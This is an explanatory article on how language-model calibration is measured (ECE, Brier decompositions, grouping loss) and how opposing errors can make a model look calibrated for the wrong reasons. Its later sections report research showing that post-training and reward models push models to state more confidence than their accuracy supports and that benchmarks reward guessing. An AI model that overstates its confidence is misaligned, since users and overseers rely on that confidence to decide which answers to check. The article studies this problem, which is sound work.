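# Compensating errors that make AI systems look well calibrated for the wrong reasons

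## Calibration and how it is measured

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Confidence is the probability the system gives that its answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 80% confidence. It is well calibrated at that level if 80 answers are correct, overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 60 are, and underconfident by 15 if 95 are. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the same figures and states the general condition that, for every value *p* between 0 and 1, a fraction *p* of the answers with confidence *p* should be correct.

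The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, where anyone with a long enough record can check whether it rained on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibration matters for AI systems because people and other software use a system's confidence to decide which answers to act on and which to check. But developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results.

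An AI system can look well calibrated because its confidence follows the evidence from answer to answer, or because one fault raises its confidence while another lowers it by about as much. The standard measures record the net outcome, so it helps to know what each one adds up.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A model's answers usually come at many levels of confidence, with too few answers at each level to estimate accuracy. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, typically ten or fifteen intervals of equal width, and calculate each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. As Guo and colleagues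 point out, the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may concern only a handful of questions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

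Here *M* is the number of bins, *n<sub>m</sub>* the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* the total. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions, with all its confidence values falling into three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 50 | 90% | 40 | 80% | +10 points |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 21 | 70% | 0 |
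| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 15 | 75% | −25 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 10 percentage points.

The signed gap, a cruder measure, is the average confidence over all the answers minus the overall accuracy. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. For this model the average confidence is 76% and 76 of the 100 answers are correct, so the signed gap is zero. The five points of overconfidence from the top bin cancel the five points of underconfidence from the bottom bin. In the ECE they add up, because the formula takes absolute values before it averages. The ECE is therefore never smaller than the size of the signed gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction or when there is only one bin. Errors can still cancel inside a bin, and the ECE does not detect this.

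Any ECE computed from a finite test is an estimate, which is why *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, favors reading the E as "estimated". The estimate also tends to be too high. If a bin holds ten answers whose true chance of being correct is 80%, exactly eight will be correct only about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, the bin shows a gap of ten points or more that is pure chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. The result also depends on where the bin edges fall. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested estimators on two-class problems constructed so that the true calibration error was known. Most of the estimators that are fitted and scored on the same answers, as binned ECE is, were too high in 69 to 98% of trials. Their own method learns a correction to the model's confidence on some of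 the answers and scores it on the rest, which gives a figure that on average does not exceed the true error. A difference of a point or two in ECE between two models, on a few hundred questions, is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. An answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total if correct and 0.81 if wrong. The score is also "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual best estimate.

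The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets them out as

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

$$= \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\overline{\text{acc}})^2 \;+\; \overline{\text{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\text{acc}})$$

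where the barred term is the overall accuracy. The first part, which forecasters call reliability, is a squared relative of the ECE: zero is perfect, and larger values mean worse calibration. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between the bins. It is large when the model's high-confidence answers really are correct much more often than its low-confidence ones, and it enters with a minus sign because it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. It is greatest when half the answers are correct, and no change to the confidence values can alter it.

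If every answer in the table above has exactly its bin's average confidence, the parts are 0.0175 for calibration, 0.0019 for resolution and 0.1824 for uncertainty, which gives a Brier score of 0.1980. Siegert notes that the parts may not add up exactly when confidence varies within a bin. The resolution is tiny because accuracy in the three bins is similar (80%, 70% and 75%), so the model's confidence is almost no help in deciding which answers to trust. Siegert's rule of thumb is that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration term, and here the resolution is much smaller.

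The Brier score can also be split in a way that isolates the signed gap. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, writes the score as the sum of three non-negative terms. The first grows when confidence values are more or less spread out than the outcomes, the second grows when confidence and correctness fail to move together, and the third, known as "calibration in the large", is the signed gap squared. The third term is zero for the invented model, so its entire Brier score comes from the first two.

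### Calibration without knowledge

A system can have an ECE of zero even if it cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the simplest case, a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is correct 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated because all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy.

The table below compares the model from the earlier example (A) with two other invented systems that have the same accuracy. System B gives every answer a confidence of 76%. System C gives 80 answers a confidence of 90%, and 72 of them are correct. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 20%, and 4 of them are correct. The last row shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin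 flip.

| | A: three bins | B: always 76% | C: 90% or 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Signed gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0019 | 0 | 0.0784 |
| Brier score | 0.1980 | 0.1824 | 0.1040 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

B and C score equally well on ECE, but C is more useful to someone who has time to check only 20 answers. C's 20 least confident answers contain 16 of the 24 mistakes. With B, the user has no reason to check one answer over another, and 20 answers chosen at random would contain about five mistakes. B even has a better Brier score than A, because A's weak resolution does not make up for its miscalibration.

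A model's confidence must have resolution as well as calibration to help users identify errors. A model with 90% accuracy that reports 90% confidence on every answer is calibrated, but its confidence gives no indication of which answers are wrong. This qualifies a common argument for calibration, also made by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, that if two models both have 90% accuracy, the calibrated one is more useful because users can identify errors from its confidence.

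Resolution and AUROC cannot replace ECE either. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so raising them all by the same amount would not change it. Resolution does not depend on whether the predicted outcome becomes more or less frequent as confidence rises. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, a classifier that is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution. Only the calibration term of the decomposition reveals the failure, with a value of 1, the worst possible.

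### How a language model shows its confidence

All of these measures use a confidence value for each answer and a verdict on whether that answer is correct. A language model's confidence value can come from several sources.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions by taking the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaling them to sum to one. For short written answers, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Researchers can also average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If the probabilities are not available, a rough substitute is to ask the same question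 ten times and count how often the most common answer appears.

*Stated numbers.* The prompt asks the model for a percentage along with its answer.

A model can express confidence through hedging phrases such as "probably" or "I am fairly sure". To score these phrases, someone has to decide what probability each one means. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest probability that each phrase suggested. In English, the range averaged 23 points. Speakers of Italian and Hindi read more confidence into the weakest phrases than speakers of the other languages did.

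*Declining to answer.* "I don't know" is also a signal, though it carries no number unless the researcher assigns one.

The confidence a model states as a number often disagrees with its token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 30 models on eight classification tasks. Across individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. Averages over whole tasks and prompts correlated better, at 0.48, so the two signals may look fairly consistent in a summary and still disagree on an individual answer.

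Which signal is best calibrated depends on the task. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst. The stated numbers clustered on multiples of five, and some fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing at random among four options. When the researchers removed the answer options and let a smaller set of models write freely, hedging words did somewhat better than token probabilities, but both were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 49 points for hedging words and 54 for token probabilities.

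A model's measured confidence in an answer can depend on the prompt used to measure it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text placed before them when reading the token probabilities. They tested all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. When only the question came before the answer, confidence averaged 14.9% and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. When the same answers followed the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and a probability, confidence averaged 73.2% and was above accuracy in all 20. Whether a model looked underconfident or overconfident therefore depended partly on the prompt. Changing the prompt moved the comparison between stated and token confidence by 28.7 points, while switching to another estimator of ECE moved it by only 0.5 to 2.7 points.

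Hedging words do not have a fixed meaning even within one model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistently 13 models answered when asked repeatedly, and treated that consistency as the models' internal confidence. They then tested how well a phrase such as "I think" predicts it. For GPT-5, the average error was 11 points when the phrase's meaning was estimated from the same set of questions, and 26 points when it was estimated from a different set.

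Whether a model declines to answer seems to depend more on its stated confidence than on whether its answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer questions and rate their confidence, then showed them their answers and let them either commit or say "I don't know". Confidence ratings given in words predicted that choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median AUROC difference of 0.13. The difference was 0.20 for numerical ratings and only 0.02 for token probabilities. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand behind an answer rather than an estimate of its truth. Whether or not that interpretation holds for other models, a calibration result for token probabilities doesn't establish that stated confidence is calibrated, and users ordinarily see only stated confidence.

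### Post-training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with senators, a gambling law and plant-breeding treaties. Post-training is everything developers do next to turn the base model into an assistant, and Lambert groups it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations so that it learns the format of question and reply. Preference fine-tuning adjusts it toward answers that people, or a model trained to predict their choices, rate more highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has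 it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and reinforces the successful attempts. Post-training can also change how confident a model is, separately from how often it is right, and base models are often better calibrated than post-trained models on multiple-choice questions.

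## What a compensating error is

Compensating errors are two or more errors that nearly cancel under the conditions tested. Climate modellers use the term when a simulation agrees with observations even though separate parts of it are wrong. Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking of climate models*, warn that such errors can mask problems in individual processes, and that a model that agrees well with observations may still give unreliable projections.

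In a calibration test, the errors are gaps between confidence and the chance of being right. Let conf(*x*) be the confidence a system gives its answer to question *x*, and *p*(*x*) the true chance that this answer is correct. The error on that question is

$$g(x) = \text{conf}(x) - p(x)$$

which, like the signed gap, is positive when the system is overconfident. Apart from chance variation, the signed gap averages *g*(*x*) over the whole test, while the ECE averages it within each bin before dropping the sign. Errors of opposite sign can therefore cancel between one bin and another, or between questions that share a bin. They can also cancel at an earlier stage, when two causes push the confidence on a single question in opposite directions and *g*(*x*) itself comes out near zero.

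"Near zero" here means too small for the test to distinguish from zero. On 1,000 answers with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a leftover gap of one point would go unnoticed. *When Dependence Disappears*, a paper on causal inference, argues more generally that because samples are finite, causes that almost cancel can mislead researchers as much as causes that cancel exactly.

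### Cancellation between confidence bins

System A, the invented model with three confidence bins, has compensating errors. Its signed gap is zero, but its ECE is 10 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both measures because the ECE measures the size of the miscalibration but not its direction.

We can also use the two numbers together to work out how much error has cancelled. Berta and colleagues prove that, in two-class problems, calibration error is the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The signed gap is the difference between those parts. For system A, the parts add up to 10 points and differ by 0, so each is 5 points.

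A single fault can cause opposite errors in different bins. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of tools that predict complications of surgery, describes a model that predicts a risk of nearly 100% for one group of patients, 75% of whom have the complication, and nearly 0% for another, 25% of whom have it. If the two groups are the same size, the average prediction and the overall rate are both about 50%. The model's only fault is that its predictions are too extreme. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, recommend measuring this fault with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of the predictions is right, below 1 when they are too extreme and above 1 when they are too moderate. They also note that comparing the average prediction with the overall rate is irrelevant on the data used to develop a model, since the two will match there anyway.

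Whether errors cancel between bins or inside one depends on where the bin edges fall. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts 25% or 75% at random for an event whose true chance is always 50%. The calibration error is 25 points if each value has its own bin, but zero if both share one. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn that this makes it hard to judge whether a lower ECE comes from better calibration or from cancellation. Narrower bins help but make the estimates noisier, and errors can still cancel among answers with exactly the same confidence.

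### Cancellation between questions

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, half of them about maths and half about history, and gives every answer a confidence of 80%.

| Subject | Answers | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 500 | 80% | 325 | 65% | +15 points |
| History | 500 | 80% | 475 | 95% | −15 points |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 80% | 0 |

The ECE is zero however the bins are chosen, as it is for any system that always reports its average accuracy. But 175 of the 200 mistakes are in maths, and the system is overconfident by 15 points for someone who asks only maths questions.

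Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call calibration "blind to potential individual errors compensating each other". In their example, a calibrated model gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them do have it, but the group consists of some people who all have cancer and others of whom only 20% do. To measure what calibration leaves out, they use a three-part split of the Brier score:

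$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Grouping loss measures how much the true chance of being correct varies among answers with the same confidence. In the maths and history example, each subject's true chance is 15 percentage points from the average of 80%, so the grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. The calibration loss is zero. The irreducible loss, 0.1375, is what would remain if the system reported 65% for maths and 95% for history. The three losses add up to 0.16.

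This calculation assumes that every question within a subject is equally hard. If some maths questions are harder than others, part of the 0.1375 is grouping loss too. Perez-Lebel and colleagues can estimate only a lower bound on grouping loss because any division into groups leaves out the variation inside them. High accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss either. They construct a classifier that is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, although every one of its confidence values is wrong. Its choices are still the best available because each value falls on the correct side of the decision threshold.

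Slicing the data reveals these errors only if the balance of overconfident and underconfident answers differs between slices. In the example, slicing by subject reveals them, but slicing by question length does not if long and short questions contain the same mix of maths and history, because accuracy is then 80% in both slices. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system can be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals and still be perfectly calibrated overall. The paper applies a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap, though a group missing from the list can still be miscalibrated.

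Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such groups without a predefined list. They train a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then average the errors among neighbours. In one test on constructed data, when the prediction was 80%, the true probability was about 60%, 80% or 92%, depending on which of three clusters the input came from. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates of the calibration errors correlated at 0.95 with the true errors.

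### Cancellation between two causes

Splitting the questions into groups cannot reveal two faults that cancel on each answer, because *g*(*x*) is then zero on every question. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An answer with a true chance of 80% has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Overconfidence squares the odds to 16 to 1, a confidence of 16/17, or 94%. Hedging then takes the square root, which returns the odds to 4 to 1, so the system reports 80%. With only the overconfidence it would report 94%, and with only the hedging it would report 67%, which is odds of 2 to 1.

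The same happens at any other true chance:

| True chance | Overconfidence alone | Hedging alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 69% | 55% | 60% |
| 80% | 94% | 67% | 80% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 81% | 95% |

(Squaring moves every chance away from 50%, so it lowers the confidence in answers that are more likely wrong than right.)

A system that reports the true chance directly would give the same confidence as this one on every question. A calibration measure is calculated from the questions, the confidence values and the outcomes, which are the same for both systems, so no such measure can distinguish them. Van Calster and colleagues define four increasingly strict grades of calibration. System A passes only the loosest, "mean" calibration, which compares average confidence with average accuracy. The maths and history system reaches the third grade, "moderate", because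 its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level it uses. The system with two faults passes "strong" calibration, which requires a match for every combination of input features and which they consider utopian.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the program's probabilities, and must tell which it received. In the basic version, it sees only the files and outcomes. Stricter versions add the program's predictions, then the ability to query it about other patients, and finally its code. If the program's probabilities equal the true chances, real and simulated outcomes follow the same distribution, and the board cannot tell them apart even with the code. The code might show that the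 program reaches 80% by way of 94%, but that would not make 80% wrong for those patients.

The size of each error depends on whether the other is present. Hedging lowers the stated confidence by 14 points with overconfidence (from 94% to 80%) and by 13 points without it (from 80% to 67%). The "sum" in the definition is therefore a running total that starts from the true chance, adds the effect of one cause and then the other, and ends at the gap a test would measure. The order in which the causes are added changes the size of each step but not the end point.

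### Noise, ignorance and deliberate correction

A compensating error has to be systematic, meaning that it recurs on new questions of the same kind. Random differences between confidence and individual outcomes can also cancel out, but they don't count. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 are right. Compared with the outcomes, its confidence is 20 points too low on each right answer and 80 points too high on each wrong one, and these differences add up to zero. If they counted as compensating errors, every calibrated system that is ever unsure would have them. The definition excludes them by comparing confidence with the true chance that an answer is right, not with a single outcome. Slices also have to be defined by features of the question, not by whether the answer turned out to be right.

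Calibration gaps measured on very small slices are noisy. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 80% to every question would show a gap of 15 points or more in about 16 of every 100 slices of 20 questions. In a slice of 500, like the maths questions above, a gap that size is about seven standard errors from zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalize their network for leaving an input with too few neighbours, because the network could otherwise isolate each example and fit the noise in single outcomes.

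Noise in the confidence values, however, can produce real errors that compensate for each other. The model that predicts 25% or 75% at random doesn't consistently lean too high or too low, but events it gives a 75% chance happen only half the time, and this will recur in any new sample.

A harder case is a system that has information only about its average accuracy. If it reports 80% for every answer, it may be identical to the maths and history system. Its errors cancel between questions, but they come from missing information rather than a pair of opposing faults. It makes sense to call them compensating errors only if the questions contain information that separates the groups where accuracy differs. Dwork and colleagues describe an event that is certain for half of all individuals and impossible for the rest, where no feasible computation can tell which are which. A prediction of 50%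 for everyone is 50 points from the true chance each time, but it is the best feasible prediction, and no slice anyone could feasibly compute would reveal a gap. Maths questions are easy to tell from history questions, so a flat 80% on both does qualify.

Deliberate recalibration uses the same arithmetic as the example with two causes. Temperature scaling, one of the methods Nixon and colleagues describe, divides a model's scores by a number *T*, which developers choose to fit a separate set of answers. With two possible outcomes, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so dividing it by *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. For a system that squares the odds, developers would choose *T* = 2, which takes the square root of the odds and would lower a probability of 94% to 80%.

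The numbers are the same as with accidental hedging, but here the developers have measured the overconfidence and chosen a correction to match it, and they can measure again when the model or the questions change. A documented correction is therefore not a compensating error, although it can become an error later. If a new version of the model no longer squares the odds and *T* = 2 stays in place, an answer with a true chance of 80% is given a confidence of 67%.

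Recalibration can also make errors on different questions cancel out. Detommaso and colleagues describe a method that shifts the confidence in each bin to match the accuracy there, which by construction makes the calibration error on those data zero. Suppose the maths and history system had originally reported 90% for everything. It would have overstated its accuracy by 25 points in maths and understated it by 5 in history, with an ECE of 10 points. Shifting every value to 80% brings the ECE to zero and improves the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16, but it triples the error in history from 5 points to 15. Nixon and colleagues found a related pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Correcting confidence bin by bin cut the ECE from 6.7 to 1.5 points, but the error measured within each object class fell only from 22.4 to 18.1. Some of the per-class error may be due to chance,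 because each class has few test pictures.

### What "for the wrong reasons" adds

When a system is calibrated for the wrong reasons, its confidence matches its accuracy on the test but would stop matching if someone removed one of the causes of that confidence. The second part is a counterfactual claim about what the system would report in a condition the test did not include. In the example with two causes, the claim is that the system would report 94% without the hedging and 67% without the overconfidence. A system that estimates 80% directly has identical test results but no such faults to remove. Where errors cancel between bins or questions, the corresponding claim is about removing a group of questions, and it can be checked with existing results.

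Researchers in causal inference have long debated how seriously to take such hidden causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes a variable that influences another along two paths whose effects cancel exactly, leaving the two variables statistically independent. Researchers usually assume that this does not happen, an assumption called faithfulness. One reason is that in linear models, the parameter values that cancel exactly have measure zero, so values picked at random from a continuous range would almost never cancel. The other is that an explanation that implies the independence whatever the parameter values is preferable to one that requires particular values. By the same reasoning, a good calibration result deserves to be taken at face value until there is some evidence of two opposing causes.

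*When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* objects that the parameters of many real systems are not random. Its main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's saltiness changes with the tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells work together to keep the internal ion balance steady, so measurements of the salt inside and outside would wrongly suggest that one has no effect on the other. Slugs with badly matched pumps were less likely to survive, so evolution favoured well-matched ones.

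Selection by developers could have a similar effect on AI systems. If developers keep whichever version of a model has the best calibration score, they will favour a version whose errors cancel just as much as a version without those errors. This makes cancellation more likely than it would be by chance. Showing that a particular model has compensating errors still requires an experiment that changes the cause of one error and leaves the cause of the other alone.

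## Overconfidence from post-training

Overconfidence from post-training is the better documented of the two opposing errors that might cancel inside a language model. Base models start out fairly well calibrated because their training minimises a loss that is high when the model gave low probability to the text that actually came next. If the model gives a group of responses too much probability in total, scaling that group down would lower the loss, so training tends to make the correction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version of this for a single probability threshold, which is a weaker condition than a low ECE. Post-training adds other objectives, and a model can do well on several of them without its probabilities matching its accuracy.

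### How training can push confidence above accuracy

Take an invented set of questions that a model cannot tell apart. Each has two possible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. The model gives the first answer with probability *q*. The base model's loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where confidence equals accuracy. Now suppose developers train the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

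$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is 0.52 at *q* = 0.6 and rises to 0.6 at *q* = 1. The best strategy is always to give the first answer, with a token probability of 100% and an accuracy of 60%, a signed gap of +40 points. A lucky guess and a sure answer both earn 1, so nothing in the reward holds *q* at 0.6.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that all reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has this tendency. Their main example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several responses to a problem, scores each as right or wrong, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Their claim that any optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response is too strong, because a mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, though the reward doesn't favour the mixture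 either. Certainty about a correct response is justified on the training problem, but it becomes overconfidence on new problems that look similar, where the model may be just as certain and wrong.

This argument concerns token probabilities. If the model also writes that it is 90% sure, that number does not affect a reward based only on correctness. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) concludes that such a reward is not biased toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Training could still raise stated confidence, but only as a side effect.

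Preference training can directly affect the confidence a model states. It often uses a reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people would choose. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each response and added a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the response. The researchers then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On school maths problems, a Llama 3 model trained with the corrected reward had an expected calibration error 6.4 points lower than one trained with the original, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. This is good evidence that the reward models' bias causes some of the overconfidence, at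 least in models of this size and age.

Overconfidence can appear in a model's wording as well as in its numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with phrases of certainty 0.82, and statements with phrases of doubt −1.86. Human raters also disliked phrases of doubt but did not favor added certainty. The bias is therefore against hedging, which is hard to reconcile with the common complaint that post-training also makes models hedge too much.

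Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. It widens the difference in log-probability between the preferred response and the rejected one, relative to the starting model. The pressure to widen it weakens as the difference grows but never reaches zero, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox*. They trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over its preference data, and its ECE rose from 28.2 points after the first pass to 41.0 after the tenth. With a ceiling on the difference, it rose from 27.9 to 36.3. However, the two versions' final ECEs differ by 4.7 points, exactly as much as their accuracies (42.9% without the ceiling and 47.6% with it). If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, the ceiling preserved accuracy without lowering average confidence, although it did reduce the number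 of wrong answers given with very high confidence.

Benchmarks also encourage guessing, because developers choose training methods partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. When "I don't know" scores zero, a model should always guess, since even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is worse than the zero for declining. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy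 incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

But a model can guess without being overconfident. If it answered every question and marked its wild guesses "5% sure", it could be perfectly calibrated, and it would score no lower on these benchmarks than a model that gave the same answers with certainty. The scoring discourages models from declining to answer, but it doesn't depend on how much confidence they state in their answers.

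Post-training usually also introduces a chat format, which divides the text into user and assistant turns. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". The effect also appeared on open-ended questions.

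The researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so the model would not have chosen most of these answers. The extra confidence therefore comes at least partly from the answer's position in the conversation. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

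### Base models and their post-trained versions

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Its plots for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and worse calibrated after it. A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues) introduced the method of asking a model whether its own answer is true and reading off the probability. According to *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), the method relied on examples in the prompt, and calibration improved with more examples. Leng and colleagues cite the GPT-4 report and the Kadavath paper as early signs that training on human feedback produces overconfidence, possibly by sharpening the model's probabilities.

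*The Alignment Paradox* reports a much larger comparison, in which Huang and colleagues asked five pairs of models 22,267 short factual questions. Each pair consisted of a base model and its post-trained "instruct" version, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In all five pairs, the instruct model had a higher ECE than the base model. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, ECE rose from 1.7 to 26.4 points. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while the instruct models each gave between 560 and 2,061.

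The higher calibration error after post-training could come from higher confidence, lower accuracy, or both. In the paper's main results, accuracy falls in every pair of base and instruct models, from 57.7% to 47.6% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. If that instruct model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 74%, compared with about 58% for the base model. Higher confidence would then explain 16 points of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and lower accuracy the other 10. However, the paper's accuracy figures conflict. For Mistral-7B, accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% in the main results but rises on both question sets in a separate breakdown. ECE is several times higher after post-training in either version, so post-training seems to worsen calibration, but it is unclear how much of the effect comes from each cause.

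Huang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series based on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a model after each stage of post-training. All the versions gave answers of about three tokens, so differences in length hardly affect the comparison. The researchers' counts give the following results for answers with at least 95% confidence:

| Stage | Share of all answers | Accuracy of these answers |
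|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 96% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 92% |
| After DPO | 24% | 88% |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 28% | 87% |

Each stage added high-confidence answers, most of them correct, but the final model was still overconfident by at least eight points on its high-confidence answers. Answer length can badly distort counts of such answers. A version of Mistral-7B that replied in full sentences gave only 13 wrong answers with 95% confidence, compared with 186 from its base model, because ordinary connecting words lowered the average probability.

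Asking an instruct model the same question again does not reliably expose these errors. The researchers took questions that an instruct model had got wrong with high confidence and sampled ten more answers to each. In 68% of cases, the model kept giving the same wrong answer. A measure of agreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on instruct models, which is barely better than chance.

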